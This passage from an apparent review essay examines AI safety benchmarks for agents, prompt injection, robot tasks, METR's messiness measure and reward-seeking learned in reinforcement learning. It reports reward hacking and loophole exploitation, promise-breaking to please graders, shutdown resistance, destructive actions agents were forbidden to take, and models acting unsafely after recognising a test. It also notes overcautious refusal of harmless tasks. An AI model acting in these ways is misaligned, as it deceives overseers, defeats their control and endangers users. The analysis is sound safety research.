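| expected but poorly understood | 33 | automated searches for new jailbreaks |
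| documented in other research but rarely tested as a safety problem | 5 | distribution shift, greater harm to vulnerable groups |
| unforeseen | 2 | herd behaviour among several interacting models |

The figure of 170 is only a mild concern, because the designers of any fixed test have to specify in advance what it measures, as they did for the crash tests that made cars safer. The low count of five in the third row is more worrying. Distribution shift is a well-documented problem, and by 2020 Taori and colleagues had already compared image models under 213 test conditions. Yet according to Yu and colleagues, safety evaluations rarely include such work. That count of five does depend on how the reviewers separated safety research from robustness research, and a broader definition of safety might have raised it.

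The reviewers recommend that every benchmark list the risks it leaves out. They found that 72 benchmarks, about a third, explicitly acknowledge such limitations, such as the possibility that models saw the test questions during training.

Most benchmarks also count all failures equally. Of the 210, 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass rates. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. In the model of effort, a developer gains as much on such a test from preventing a rude answer as from preventing a dangerous one, and will start with whichever takes less effort to fix. Raw pass rates also don't account for how often real users make each kind of request.

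### Agents in sandboxes

An AI agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser, a command line or email. Agents need their own tests because they can take actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, whereas a filter can catch harmful text before anyone reads it. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) found 40 agent-safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026, only two of them from 2023.

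Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 run in a sandbox, a simplified and isolated computer environment where an agent's actions have no outside effect. Four run real tools inside isolated containers, one uses a language model to make up the tools' responses, and one, WASP, uses live systems. In 26, the agent has only a fixed set of tools. In 24, the score measures only safety, so an agent that refused every request would be rated perfectly safe.

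The table counts the benchmarks that make each danger a main target. Some have more than one.

| Danger | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| several agents interacting | 9 |
| corrupted or lost memory | 7 |
| leaks of private data | 6 |
| loss of human control over the agent | 6 |
| instructions planted by an attacker | 5 |
| mistakes with tools | 5 |
| harmful requests from the user | 4 |
| breaking rules to reach a goal | 4 |
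| harm to the physical or wider environment | 3 |
| unreliable or inconsistent behaviour | 0 |

The last row includes agents that refuse a dangerous request but carry it out when the user rewords it, that invent a fact and act on it, or that let one early mistake spoil every later step. Seven benchmarks touch on such problems, but none has them as its main subject. Li and colleagues think these may be among the most common failures in real use. They can happen without an attack, since ordinary users word the same request in different ways every day.

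Counting benchmarks can also make a danger look better covered than it is. Of the seven benchmarks that cover memory, six focus on it, and all six test whether an attacker can corrupt it. None tests a problem that arises without an attacker. When a conversation grows too long, the agent's software summarises it, and the summary can drop an instruction such as "ask before acting". Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which this happened and agents took destructive actions that their users had explicitly forbidden.

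One author made the initial classifications, using language models only to flag entries for a second look, so individual entries are open to dispute. But changing a few of them would hardly affect the dominance of sandboxes.

### Do realistic tests find more unsafe behaviour?

Li and colleagues argue that agents behave less safely in more realistic environments, which would make the many sandboxed results too optimistic. Their main evidence is a comparison of two benchmarks. In OpenAgentSafety, which runs real tools in containers, agents behaved unsafely in 50–86% of the tasks that carried a safety risk, even when the user asked for nothing harmful. In ToolEmu, where GPT-4 simulates the tools' responses, the figure was 23.9%.

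The 23.9% is the result for ToolEmu's safest agent, whereas 50–86% is a range. Even the bottom of that range is twice as high, but the gap could have several causes, because the two benchmarks used different tasks and tested different models, and ToolEmu's results are about two years older.

Other figures in the survey don't fit the argument well. Agent Security Bench, which is sandboxed, reports an average success rate of up to 84.3% for its most effective attacks. In another sandboxed test, Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 97% of trials. In WASP, the one live benchmark, attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents were often not capable enough to complete the attacker's goal. WASP calls this "security by incompetence". A realistic environment can therefore make a weak agent look safer, because the agent has more chances to fail at the harmful task.

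A fairer comparison would give the same models the same tasks and change only the environment.

### Do the benchmarks rank models alike?

Li and colleagues also compared twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests from its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules when under pressure to meet a target.

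They measured agreement among the rankings with Kendall's W:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of benchmarks and n is the number of models. S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank across the four benchmarks and the average total. W is 1 if all the benchmarks rank the models identically. For the 11 models with complete results, Li and colleagues report W = 0.10 and conclude that the rankings agree no better than random ones.

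Some disagreement is expected, because refusing to help a criminal and ignoring a planted instruction are different safety properties. InjecAgent also could hardly rank these models, since ten of the 11 scored zero. But a W of 0.10 is suspiciously low, since four unrelated rankings would give about 0.25 on average. One of the rankings may be reversed.

The problem is probably in the AgentDojo column. The table shows the share of unsafe results for five of the models, with that column both as published and reversed.

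| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo, as published | AgentDojo, reversed | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 60% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 8% | 42% | 16% |

Li and colleagues calculated the attackers' success rate as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score, which is correct only if security means the share of attacks the agent resisted. But the AI security company Invariant Labs defines security as whether an attacker can achieve their goal, and *Render Before Reading* (2026) also says that an agent meets the security check by completing the attacker's goal. On that reading, the published attack success rate of 100% means that every attack failed. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the documentation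 for what appears to be the version used in the survey, gives both meanings. It defines security as avoiding the attacker's goal and then, in brackets, as the attack success rate.

Other results make the published figures hard to believe. The three models that supposedly obeyed every planted instruction in AgentDojo obeyed none of the 50 in InjecAgent. Inspect Evals gives an AgentDojo attack success rate of 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model than Claude Opus 4.6. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) reports at most 6% for seven newer models when the attacker uses the benchmark's fixed goals. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports a rate of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests of planted instructions.

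None of these figures comes from the same models on exactly the same test, and results vary widely between tests. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), attacks on agents doing legal work succeeded 9.5–12.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 58–59% of the time against GPT-5.4. Llama 4 Maverick's result on InjecAgent also fits the published column better than the reversed one, because it was by far the worst model on that test but would be fairly safe on AgentDojo if the column were reversed.

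With the usual correction for ties, W is 0.19 for the scores as published and 0.56 with the AgentDojo column reversed. The reversal would mean that the benchmarks agree moderately well, though much of the agreement would come from Grok 4.20, which would score worst of the 11 models on all four benchmarks. Until someone checks the column, the survey is weak evidence that safety rankings contradict each other.

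### When a safety score follows capability

Two benchmarks can also agree because both measure general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely safety scores followed capability. The title is their term for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put every benchmark on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. If B is the table of scores and PC₁ the list of weights, the capability score of model i is

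(B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the models. Ren and colleagues ranked the models by this number and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant safer behaviour.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
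| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | refusing despite attempts to get round safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology questions | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

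The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by this standard ETHICS and TruthfulQA looked like capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The image test with a perturbation limit of 8/255 was not one of them, and its correlation with ordinary accuracy on ImageNet photographs was −42%.

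A safety property can matter even if it correlates highly with general capabilities, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect, whatever the reason. But its rising TruthfulQA score is no evidence that the developer worked on safety, because ordinary progress would have raised the score anyway. This effect is spillover in the model of effort. A test can do more to steer safety work when spillover is small or negative. For sycophancy it was negative, because sycophancy got worse as the study's models became more capable. Those models, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, are now old, and the correlations may have changed.

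Khan and Hadfield-Menell combined the prompts of five benchmarks with one another's scorers and found that benchmarks that claim to test the same danger may not do so. Benchmarks that measure protection of privacy should rank models similarly on it, but their privacy rankings correlated at only 0.29 on average. Within a single benchmark, the rankings for privacy and for other harms correlated at 0.69. A model's privacy rank therefore depended more on the choice of benchmark than on anything specific to privacy. Political campaigning and hate showed the same pattern, but benchmarks agreed well on fraud, with a correlation of 0.84.

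The disagreement over privacy came largely from borderline questions, such as how someone could use a data breach to obtain personal information. Some scorers mark any substantial explanation as unsafe, while others mark only answers that give usable detail. Changing the scorer generally moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, although with 13 models the difference was barely significant. OpenAI reports a similar difficulty in *GPT-5.5*, where it attributes a low score for hateful content to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

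These results don't refute Ren and colleagues, because the crossed evaluation used mostly small models of similar size, whose capabilities probably varied much less. It also tested refusals of harmful requests, and Ren and colleagues had not found that scores on such tests rise with capability. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also cite a 2026 study by David Gringras, who found that results from one safety benchmark hardly generalised to others. A developer who improves a model's privacy score may therefore have met only one benchmark's definition of privacy.

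### From chat to spreadsheets and robots

Developers have trained chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and many benchmarks check whether they do. It is less certain that a model will still refuse when it is working as an agent and can take actions.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks where the model operated a computer through its screen. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*, the company found some kinds of misuse that were "absent or much rarer in text-only interactions". Anthropic concluded that its standard training was probably less effective in this setting. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, gave similar results. Yet on AgentHarm, where agents use simple artificial tools, Claude Opus 4.6 had an unsafe score of only 6%. Its refusals therefore carried over better to the tools in an established benchmark than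 to the screen tasks, which Anthropic was still testing in a pilot.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a robotics study, comes closest to changing only the environment. It tests six models on 11 tasks set in a laboratory or a family kitchen. Each instruction sounds harmless but is dangerous in its scene. In one task, a person asks the robot to clear a knife off a chopping board when the only free space is a child's toy box. The safe response is to decline and tell the person why.

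Every task came in six settings, each with the information needed to spot the danger. In the simplest, the model read a description and said what a robot should do. In the most realistic, it saw camera images and controlled a simulated robot arm. If the model declined, the person insisted up to three times without adding any information about the danger.

The share of runs with unsafe actions rose from 14% in the simplest setting to 47% with the simulated arm, and it rose in all 11 tasks. But the whole increase came from the three open-weight models.

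| Model | Unsafe when describing what a robot should do | Unsafe when controlling the simulated arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | between 11% and 31% in every setting, with no trend | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 10% or less in every setting | |

In 73% of unsafe runs, across all settings, the models pointed out the danger before acting. DeepSeek's model noted that the two liquids it was about to mix would produce chlorine gas, mixed them anyway and mentioned the gas in its report. After first declining, models gave in when pressed in 22% of runs in which they controlled a robot, compared with 10% in chat. The two GPT models never gave in. They were also the most reluctant to do harmless tasks, leaving 20% and 28% of them unfinished when controlling a robot, compared with 9–12% for the other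 models.

Alt suggests that safety training covers conversations much better than robot control, and that the companies behind the other three models may train theirs more broadly for acting with tools. That would fit the idea that test environments steer safety work, since developers would have built the safety property mainly for the setting they tested. But outsiders can't see the training data, and the closed models may just be more capable generally. The three models' refusals also carried over to robots without a public benchmark like SayDo, though the companies may have had similar tests of their own.

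The study was limited to a simulated robot and only 11 tasks. It also relied on a language model to judge the answers in settings where the tested model gave a single reply, though Alt checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 48. Most of the instructions would be harmless in other situations, so SayDo tests whether a model notices and acts on a danger more than whether it refuses a malicious user. Alt cites smaller studies from 2026 in which models refused openly harmful requests in chat but carried them out through tool calls or a robot.

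SayDo also measured evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Where Alt could read a model's reasoning, signs that it suspected a test appeared in 19% of the single-reply runs and 6% of the runs in which it controlled a robot step by step. Most of these signs came from DeepSeek's model, which acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. If suspicion makes models more careful, the results understate the danger in real use. But in one run, the same model guessed that it was in a test, decided that it was probably expected to pour the chemicals, and did so.

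Agent benchmarks also neglect differences between languages. Li and colleagues describe the field's definitions of harm as overwhelmingly Western and English-centred, and they found no agent benchmark that systematically compares safety across languages. An agent that refused a request in English but carried it out in Swahili would probably lose no points on any of the 40 benchmarks. The survey did not measure how often this happens.

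### Did the tested properties improve?

Agents have become much better at several things that benchmarks test repeatedly.

| Safety property | Earlier result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|
| refusing harmful tasks (AgentHarm) | GPT-4o completed 48–55% | unsafe scores of 4% for GPT-5.4, 6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 74% for Grok 4.20 |
| ignoring planted instructions (InjecAgent, stronger attacks) | GPT-4 followed 47% | ten of 12 models followed none of 50 |
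| ignoring planted instructions (AgentDojo, fixed goals) | 31% or 48% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded, depending on the version of the test | at most 6% succeeded against any of seven models |

The samples and scoring differ between years, but those differences are unlikely to explain such large drops. Grok 4.20 shows that a benchmark doesn't lead every developer to improve the property it tests.

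Some of the improvement is narrow. *On Task, Off Track* replaced AgentDojo's fixed attacker goals with goals closer to the user's own task, and the higher of its two attack success rates rose from 2.3% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 1.5% to 7.5% for Claude Opus 5. The American standards agency NIST reports that an earlier model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but that attacks developed specifically for it succeeded far more often. The Honda CR-V had a comparable weakness, braking for a dummy in dark clothes but not for one with reflective strips.

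Testing only one attempt per attack also makes a model look safer than it is. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

InjecAgent and AgentDojo appeared in 2024, and attack success rates on both had fallen sharply by 2026. This timing is consistent with the benchmarks steering safety work. But companies were also starting to sell agents that read customers' email and browse the web, so they had a strong reason to deal with planted instructions even without a public benchmark. OpenAI even trained a separate model to attack its own systems. The benchmarks and the improvement could both have come from the same concern about agents.

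The screen tasks are more useful for telling these explanations apart, because Anthropic had worked on refusals all along and the gap still persisted from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6. If later versions improve quickly now that Anthropic has measured the problem, that would be better evidence that test environments steer development. No such comparison is possible yet for consistency under rewording, because none of the 40 agent benchmarks was mainly about it, so there are no earlier scores to show whether it fell behind.

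## Do curated tasks prepare AI agents for messy work?

Developers mostly test AI agents on curated tasks, which come with clear instructions, everything the agent needs, and a result that a program can check, such as software that must pass a set of tests. Much paid work is messier because clients may not know what they want, plans depend on other people, circumstances change halfway through, and nobody has a correct answer to check the work against. An agent that has practised only on curated tasks may lack both the skills for such work and the habits that keep it from doing damage.

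### Which jobs do the benchmarks resemble?

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (March 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the American labour market. They used O*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations and the activities each involves. They took only a sample from large benchmarks with many similar tasks, which left 10,288 tasks. They then gave GPT-5 each task's instructions and asked it to list every field of work and every skill the task called on. Two people checked 90 of the results, and agreement was about 90%.

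The examples were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field that accounts for 7.6% of American jobs. Most of the examples in that field involved programming. Other fields had very few examples, even though people in them do most of their work on computers.

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
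| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks were similarly unbalanced in the skills they tested. They mostly tested two of the 41 skills, getting information and working with computers, and barely tested dealing with other people, which is part of nearly every job.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to "methodological convenience", meaning that benchmark designers favour fields where tasks are easy to write down and results are easy to verify. Tests can show whether a program works, for example, while two good lawyers may disagree about a contract. This explanation is plausible, but the study measured only the imbalance, not its cause. The imbalance may also arise because benchmark designers tend to be programmers and because coding was one of the first jobs for which companies could sell agents. Since the researchers took about 300 tasks from most of the large benchmarks, a field's percentage depends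 more on how many benchmarks cover it than on how much developers use them.

Other fields can be tested. GDPval, a benchmark that grades work products from a range of occupations, covers nearly half of the fields in the study with only 220 tasks. People wrote those tasks, which costs more than generating them automatically.

Wang and colleagues concede that programming skill may carry over to other fields, because software can do work in many of them. This is spillover in the model of effort. Spillover seems less likely for safety, since each field has its own ways of causing harm. A legal agent can reveal a client's secrets or miss a court deadline, and fixing bugs doesn't teach an agent to avoid either. Yet developers can protect against some of these dangers without a popular benchmark for the field. In the tests of planted instructions described earlier, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6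 resisted attacks during legal work far better than GPT-5.4 did.

### How messy are METR's tasks?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier AI, has tried to measure messiness. Its best-known statistic is the time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated it from 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software and AI research. They found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

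Kwa and colleagues then examined how their tasks differed from ordinary work. They listed 16 features, called messiness factors, that are common in real work and that they expected to make a task harder for an agent. For example, the situation may be new, a resource may run out, or the agent may have to coordinate with others in real time. A task's messiness score, m, is the number of these features it has. The researchers predicted the success rate on each task from its length alone and compared the prediction with the actual rate. On their main set of tasks, the result was roughly

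actual rate − predicted rate = a − 0.081m

where a is a constant. Each additional factor therefore went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length had left unexplained.

The tasks were fairly tidy by this measure. They averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

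Agents improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. On tasks that take a person less than an hour, success rates had risen by 40 percentage points in both groups since the start of 2023.

### A delay or a barrier?

These results may mean that messiness only delays progress. At the pace of those 40 points, a task with three extra factors would reach a given success rate a little over a year later than a tidy one. Tidy tests would then be a good guide to what agents could soon do in messier conditions, and developers would need to do little about messiness except wait.

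The other reading is that METR compared tidy tasks with slightly less tidy ones. Even the messier group had no task with a messiness score above 8, and a program could grade all of them. None involved working with or against other agents, few penalized a single mistake, and the environment seldom changed unless the agent changed it. Equal rates of improvement on tasks scoring 2 and 6 are weak evidence about work that would score 12.

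Kwa and colleagues found no sign that agents' improvement had plateaued on the messier tasks, but they wrote that the differences between their tasks and real work "cast doubt" on whether the rapid improvement would carry over. They also tested agents on five real issues from METR's own software, which outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve as its maintainers. The agents did about as well as their time horizons predicted when task length was based on the contractors' times, but worse than predicted when it was based on the maintainers' times. A one-hour time horizon therefore means an hour of work for a competent newcomer, and someone who knows the project might finish the same job in ten minutes.

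METR has since become more explicit about the limits. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page last updated in May 2026, describes METR's tasks as "cleaner" than real paid work. METR also reports that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. It considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks for the strongest models.

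In January 2026, METR published a note in which one of the 2025 paper's main authors listed further limits. Time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. According to the note, METR doesn't report the length of task at which agents succeed 99% of the time because measuring it would require about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. An agent that deletes the wrong database once in 500 jobs would look perfect on most benchmarks. DARPA's 60-mile race had the same problem with rare failures.

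METR's results are good evidence that moderate messiness causes a delay. They support neither reading for work that would score 9 or more for messiness.

### Freelance projects and desk lamps

Results on more realistic work can change quickly. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives agents real freelance projects that clients paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent managed this in 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

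Agents trained on curated tasks improved enough at real projects that a 2025 judgment that they were useless for such work would have been wrong within about a year. Skills from curated tasks may have carried over, or developers may have started training on work that resembles freelance projects, but the improvement alone doesn't show the cause.

The index is made up of freelance projects, which a client has already separated from other work and described for a stranger, so they are tidier than most of what an employee does. Wang and colleagues mapped nine of the projects and found that they covered about a fifth of the fields of work and a sixth of the skills, although the full index may cover more. The score also depends only on the finished product, so an agent that copied someone else's work or ignored the client's instructions about private data could still count as a success if the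 result looked good.

*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) tested a recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on a task in Cairo that involved shops, traffic and other people. Over five afternoon shifts in October 2026, the model managed two human workers by chat. It had 7,000 Egyptian pounds to have them build as many USB desk lamps as possible, and they built two.

The first lamp worked by the third shift, so the design was not the problem. The model needed stands but had bought only one of the five a shop had in stock. In 12 of 19 cases, shops lacked the requested item, had the wrong kind or had too few. About 60 phone calls and emails produced no usable price, partly because the model's email tool didn't show the full text of some replies. But Ahmed and Khalil blame the model's decisions more than these setbacks. The model sent parts to a technician 75 minutes away, and rides and a courier accounted for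 about two thirds of the money spent. On the last afternoon, the model stopped responding because its provider had run out of capacity. It hadn't told the workers when to leave for the delivery address, and one of them eventually suggested going anyway.

Ahmed and Khalil then built a simulation of the first two shifts, in which another language model plays the workers, the shops and the city. Their early versions were too easy. In one, the agent taped light strips inside cardboard tubes without ever testing the design, and the lamps worked every time. So they made setbacks happen about as often as they had in Cairo. In this tougher version, GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp. With a one-page note on where to buy parts and who could wire them, it delivered 9.2. Claude Opus 5.5 delivered 2.2 lamps without the note and 4.6 with it.

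Much of the difficulty was therefore a lack of local knowledge, which fits METR's finding about contractors and maintainers. The comparison between the two models is less reliable, because Ahmed and Khalil wrote the note around GPT-6.1 Sol's mistakes. They also show mathematically why a simulation may suit one model better than another. If J is an agent's expected score in the real world and Ĵ its expected score in the simulation, then

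|J − Ĵ| ≤ R × (sum of the expected simulation errors at each step)

where R is the highest possible score. The errors are averaged over the situations that this particular agent would reach. A simulation built from one model's experience can be accurate for that model and misleading for another that tries different shops.

Realistic tests are also expensive. Technicians in Cairo missed a promised time in three of five cases, but five cases are far too few to estimate how often they are late. Ahmed and Khalil calculate that a reasonably precise estimate of that rate would take about 13 experiments of the same size. A programming benchmark can run thousands of trials overnight, and this difference in cost probably keeps developers on curated tasks as much as any preference does.

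### When a test becomes training material

The choice of tasks can affect agents directly, as well as through the people who build them. A reinforcement learning environment is a task with an automatic grader, on which developers train a model by rewarding high scores. The January note from METR points out that any task a program can grade can become such an environment, and developers already train their models extensively on these. To make an automatically graded test that doesn't overestimate real-world performance at all, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies use for training, which the note describes as hard.

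The quality that makes a task convenient for testing also makes it convenient for training, so tests often consist of tasks like those the model was trained on.

Companies now run this kind of training on a large scale. In his lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Nathan Lambert (2026) puts the number of environments at about a million and says that reinforcement learning now generally uses more computing power than pretraining. His example is Beam, a model whose developer pretrained it on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for another four weeks.

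With so much training, mistakes in the graders matter more, because they teach a model the wrong behaviour as well as giving it a wrong score. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven of them. On one set of airline-booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%, so a model trained on such tasks would be rewarded for doing nothing. A likely reason is that the right response to some customers is to leave their booking alone, and a grader that checks only the booking can't distinguish a justified refusal from inaction.

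Caban also describes a study in which Seshadri and colleagues compared the simulated customers that many benchmarks use with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on a set of retail tasks. The simulated customers were more polite and asked more questions. Swapping one simulated customer for another changed agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points, and the simulations were less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An agent that learns from simulated customers will therefore practice mostly with unusually polite customers.

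Models can also learn to exploit flaws they weren't meant to find. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with built-in loopholes. One kind let the model tamper with its own reward, and another had it evaluate its own work. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

### Learning to please the grader

Beyond exploiting particular loopholes, a model may learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, which researchers call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that tries to follow their intent.

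Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. The team, from OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Putting this information in the instructions might have led a capable model to recognise a test.

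Both copies then faced the same coding task, in which the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The gap between the two copies measures how much the grader's supposed preference matters:

gap = (broken promises if the grader wants completion) − (broken promises if the grader wants honesty)

| Version of o3 | Grader wants completion | Grader wants honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
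| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version might just have been more impressionable in general. To check, Højmark and colleagues taught models about harmless preferences, such as which of two coding styles the grader, users or developers liked. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. Learning to cheat on tests had a similar effect on another model, gpt-oss-120b. The version that had learned to cheat shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

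OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found that the training did not have the same effect. Olmo 3 may have had less of this training or a different kind, but one attempt by a student on a course can't settle which difference matters.

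### Would more varied tasks help?

Making narrow training more varied had helped image models cope with natural changes, but several researchers expect it to be insufficient or even harmful as a remedy for reward-seeking.

Højmark and colleagues argue that adding new situations won't expose a reward-seeking model, since it can work out what each new grader rewards and still get full marks. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, enough diversity will make a language model's tendency to think about rewards dominant, even if it starts out slight.

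Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more formal framework for calculating why a trait becomes more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including trying to please the grader.

Suppose a developer can run 100,000 training attempts. If the attempts are spread over 100 environments, each environment gets 1,000, and a trick that works in only one environment can earn up to 1,000 rewards. With 100,000 environments, each gets one attempt, and the same trick can earn at most one reward. A strategy that works everywhere can earn up to 100,000 rewards in both cases, so variety favors general strategies over narrow tricks.

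But doing what the user wants is also a general strategy. Suppose that graders wrongly reject the intended behaviour in a fraction q of attempts and reward something else. A fully capable model that does what the user wants earns a reward in a fraction 1 − q of its attempts, while one that perfectly predicts what the grader will reward earns a reward every time. If q is zero, both models earn the same reward. As q grows, training increasingly favours the model that predicts the grader. On this simple picture, adding a thousand environments with inaccurate graders would make the problem worse. Correcting the graders in existing environments would help, though even perfect graders would not remove reward-seeking that a model had already learned.

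### Behaviour that a task score ignores

Most task scores record whether the agent reached the goal, but usually not whether it asked before taking an irreversible step, left other people's files alone, or admitted that it had failed. The differences Kwa and colleagues list between their tasks and real work help explain why an agent would get little practice at these behaviors.

| Feature of METR's 2025 tasks | Safety behaviour that gets little practice |
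|---|---|
| few tasks punish a single mistake | asking before an irreversible step |
| no other agents are at work | leaving other people's files and work alone |
| a program calculates the score | admitting failure or doubt |
| few tasks have tight limits on resources | staying within a budget |
| little changes unless the agent acts | checking whether an instruction is still valid |

Some of these behaviours can even lower a score. METR's January note says that none of its tasks involve a conversation with a person, so an agent that stopped to ask permission would get no answer. An agent that deleted a colleague's files to free up disk space could still pass if the program checked only the final result. An agent that reported failure would score zero, as would one that falsely claimed success, though a grader might occasionally believe the false claim. In the model of effort, these safety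 properties have a weight of zero or less.

Some tests score safety properties, at least in part. The simulated lamp project gives an agent zero if it exceeds its budget, however many lamps it delivers. METR's staff review suspicious runs for cheating and can change the score. In Højmark and colleagues' promise-breaking task, honesty conflicts with completing the task, so an agent can't do well on both. The robot tests described earlier scored whether a model declined a dangerous step, and a few of the agent-safety benchmarks check for rule-breaking.

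OpenAI has gone further and trained models on such behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote realistic situations from health, science, education and other fields to measure and reward truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction). In a summary of the work, OpenAI reports that the improvements extended well beyond the training situations and persisted when people or programs tried to undermine them. If so, a safety property rewarded in training can carry over to untested conditions, and varied training situations may help more than the theory of reward-seeking suggests.

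The o3 results are a reason for caution. When the late version believed that the grader wanted honesty, it broke its promise only 9% of the time, so a test under that belief alone would have made it look fairly trustworthy. Training on honesty could make a model honest, or it could teach the model that graders like honesty. Ordinary tests can't easily distinguish these two outcomes, even in unfamiliar situations, because the model may expect the same kind of grader there. A more informative check would be to take the models that OpenAI trained on good behaviour, teach a copy of each that its grader no longer cares about honesty, and see whether the copy still keeps its promises.

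## How close can a test before release come to real use?

Developers test a model before release partly to predict how it will behave afterwards. The prediction can fail if the model can distinguish the test from real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, considers it much harder to find out whether a model will misbehave than what it can do. A model that picks up signs of a test may pass an honesty test by behaving honestly only while it is tested, but those signs alone wouldn't help it pass a hard mathematics test.

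### Recognising a test and acting on it

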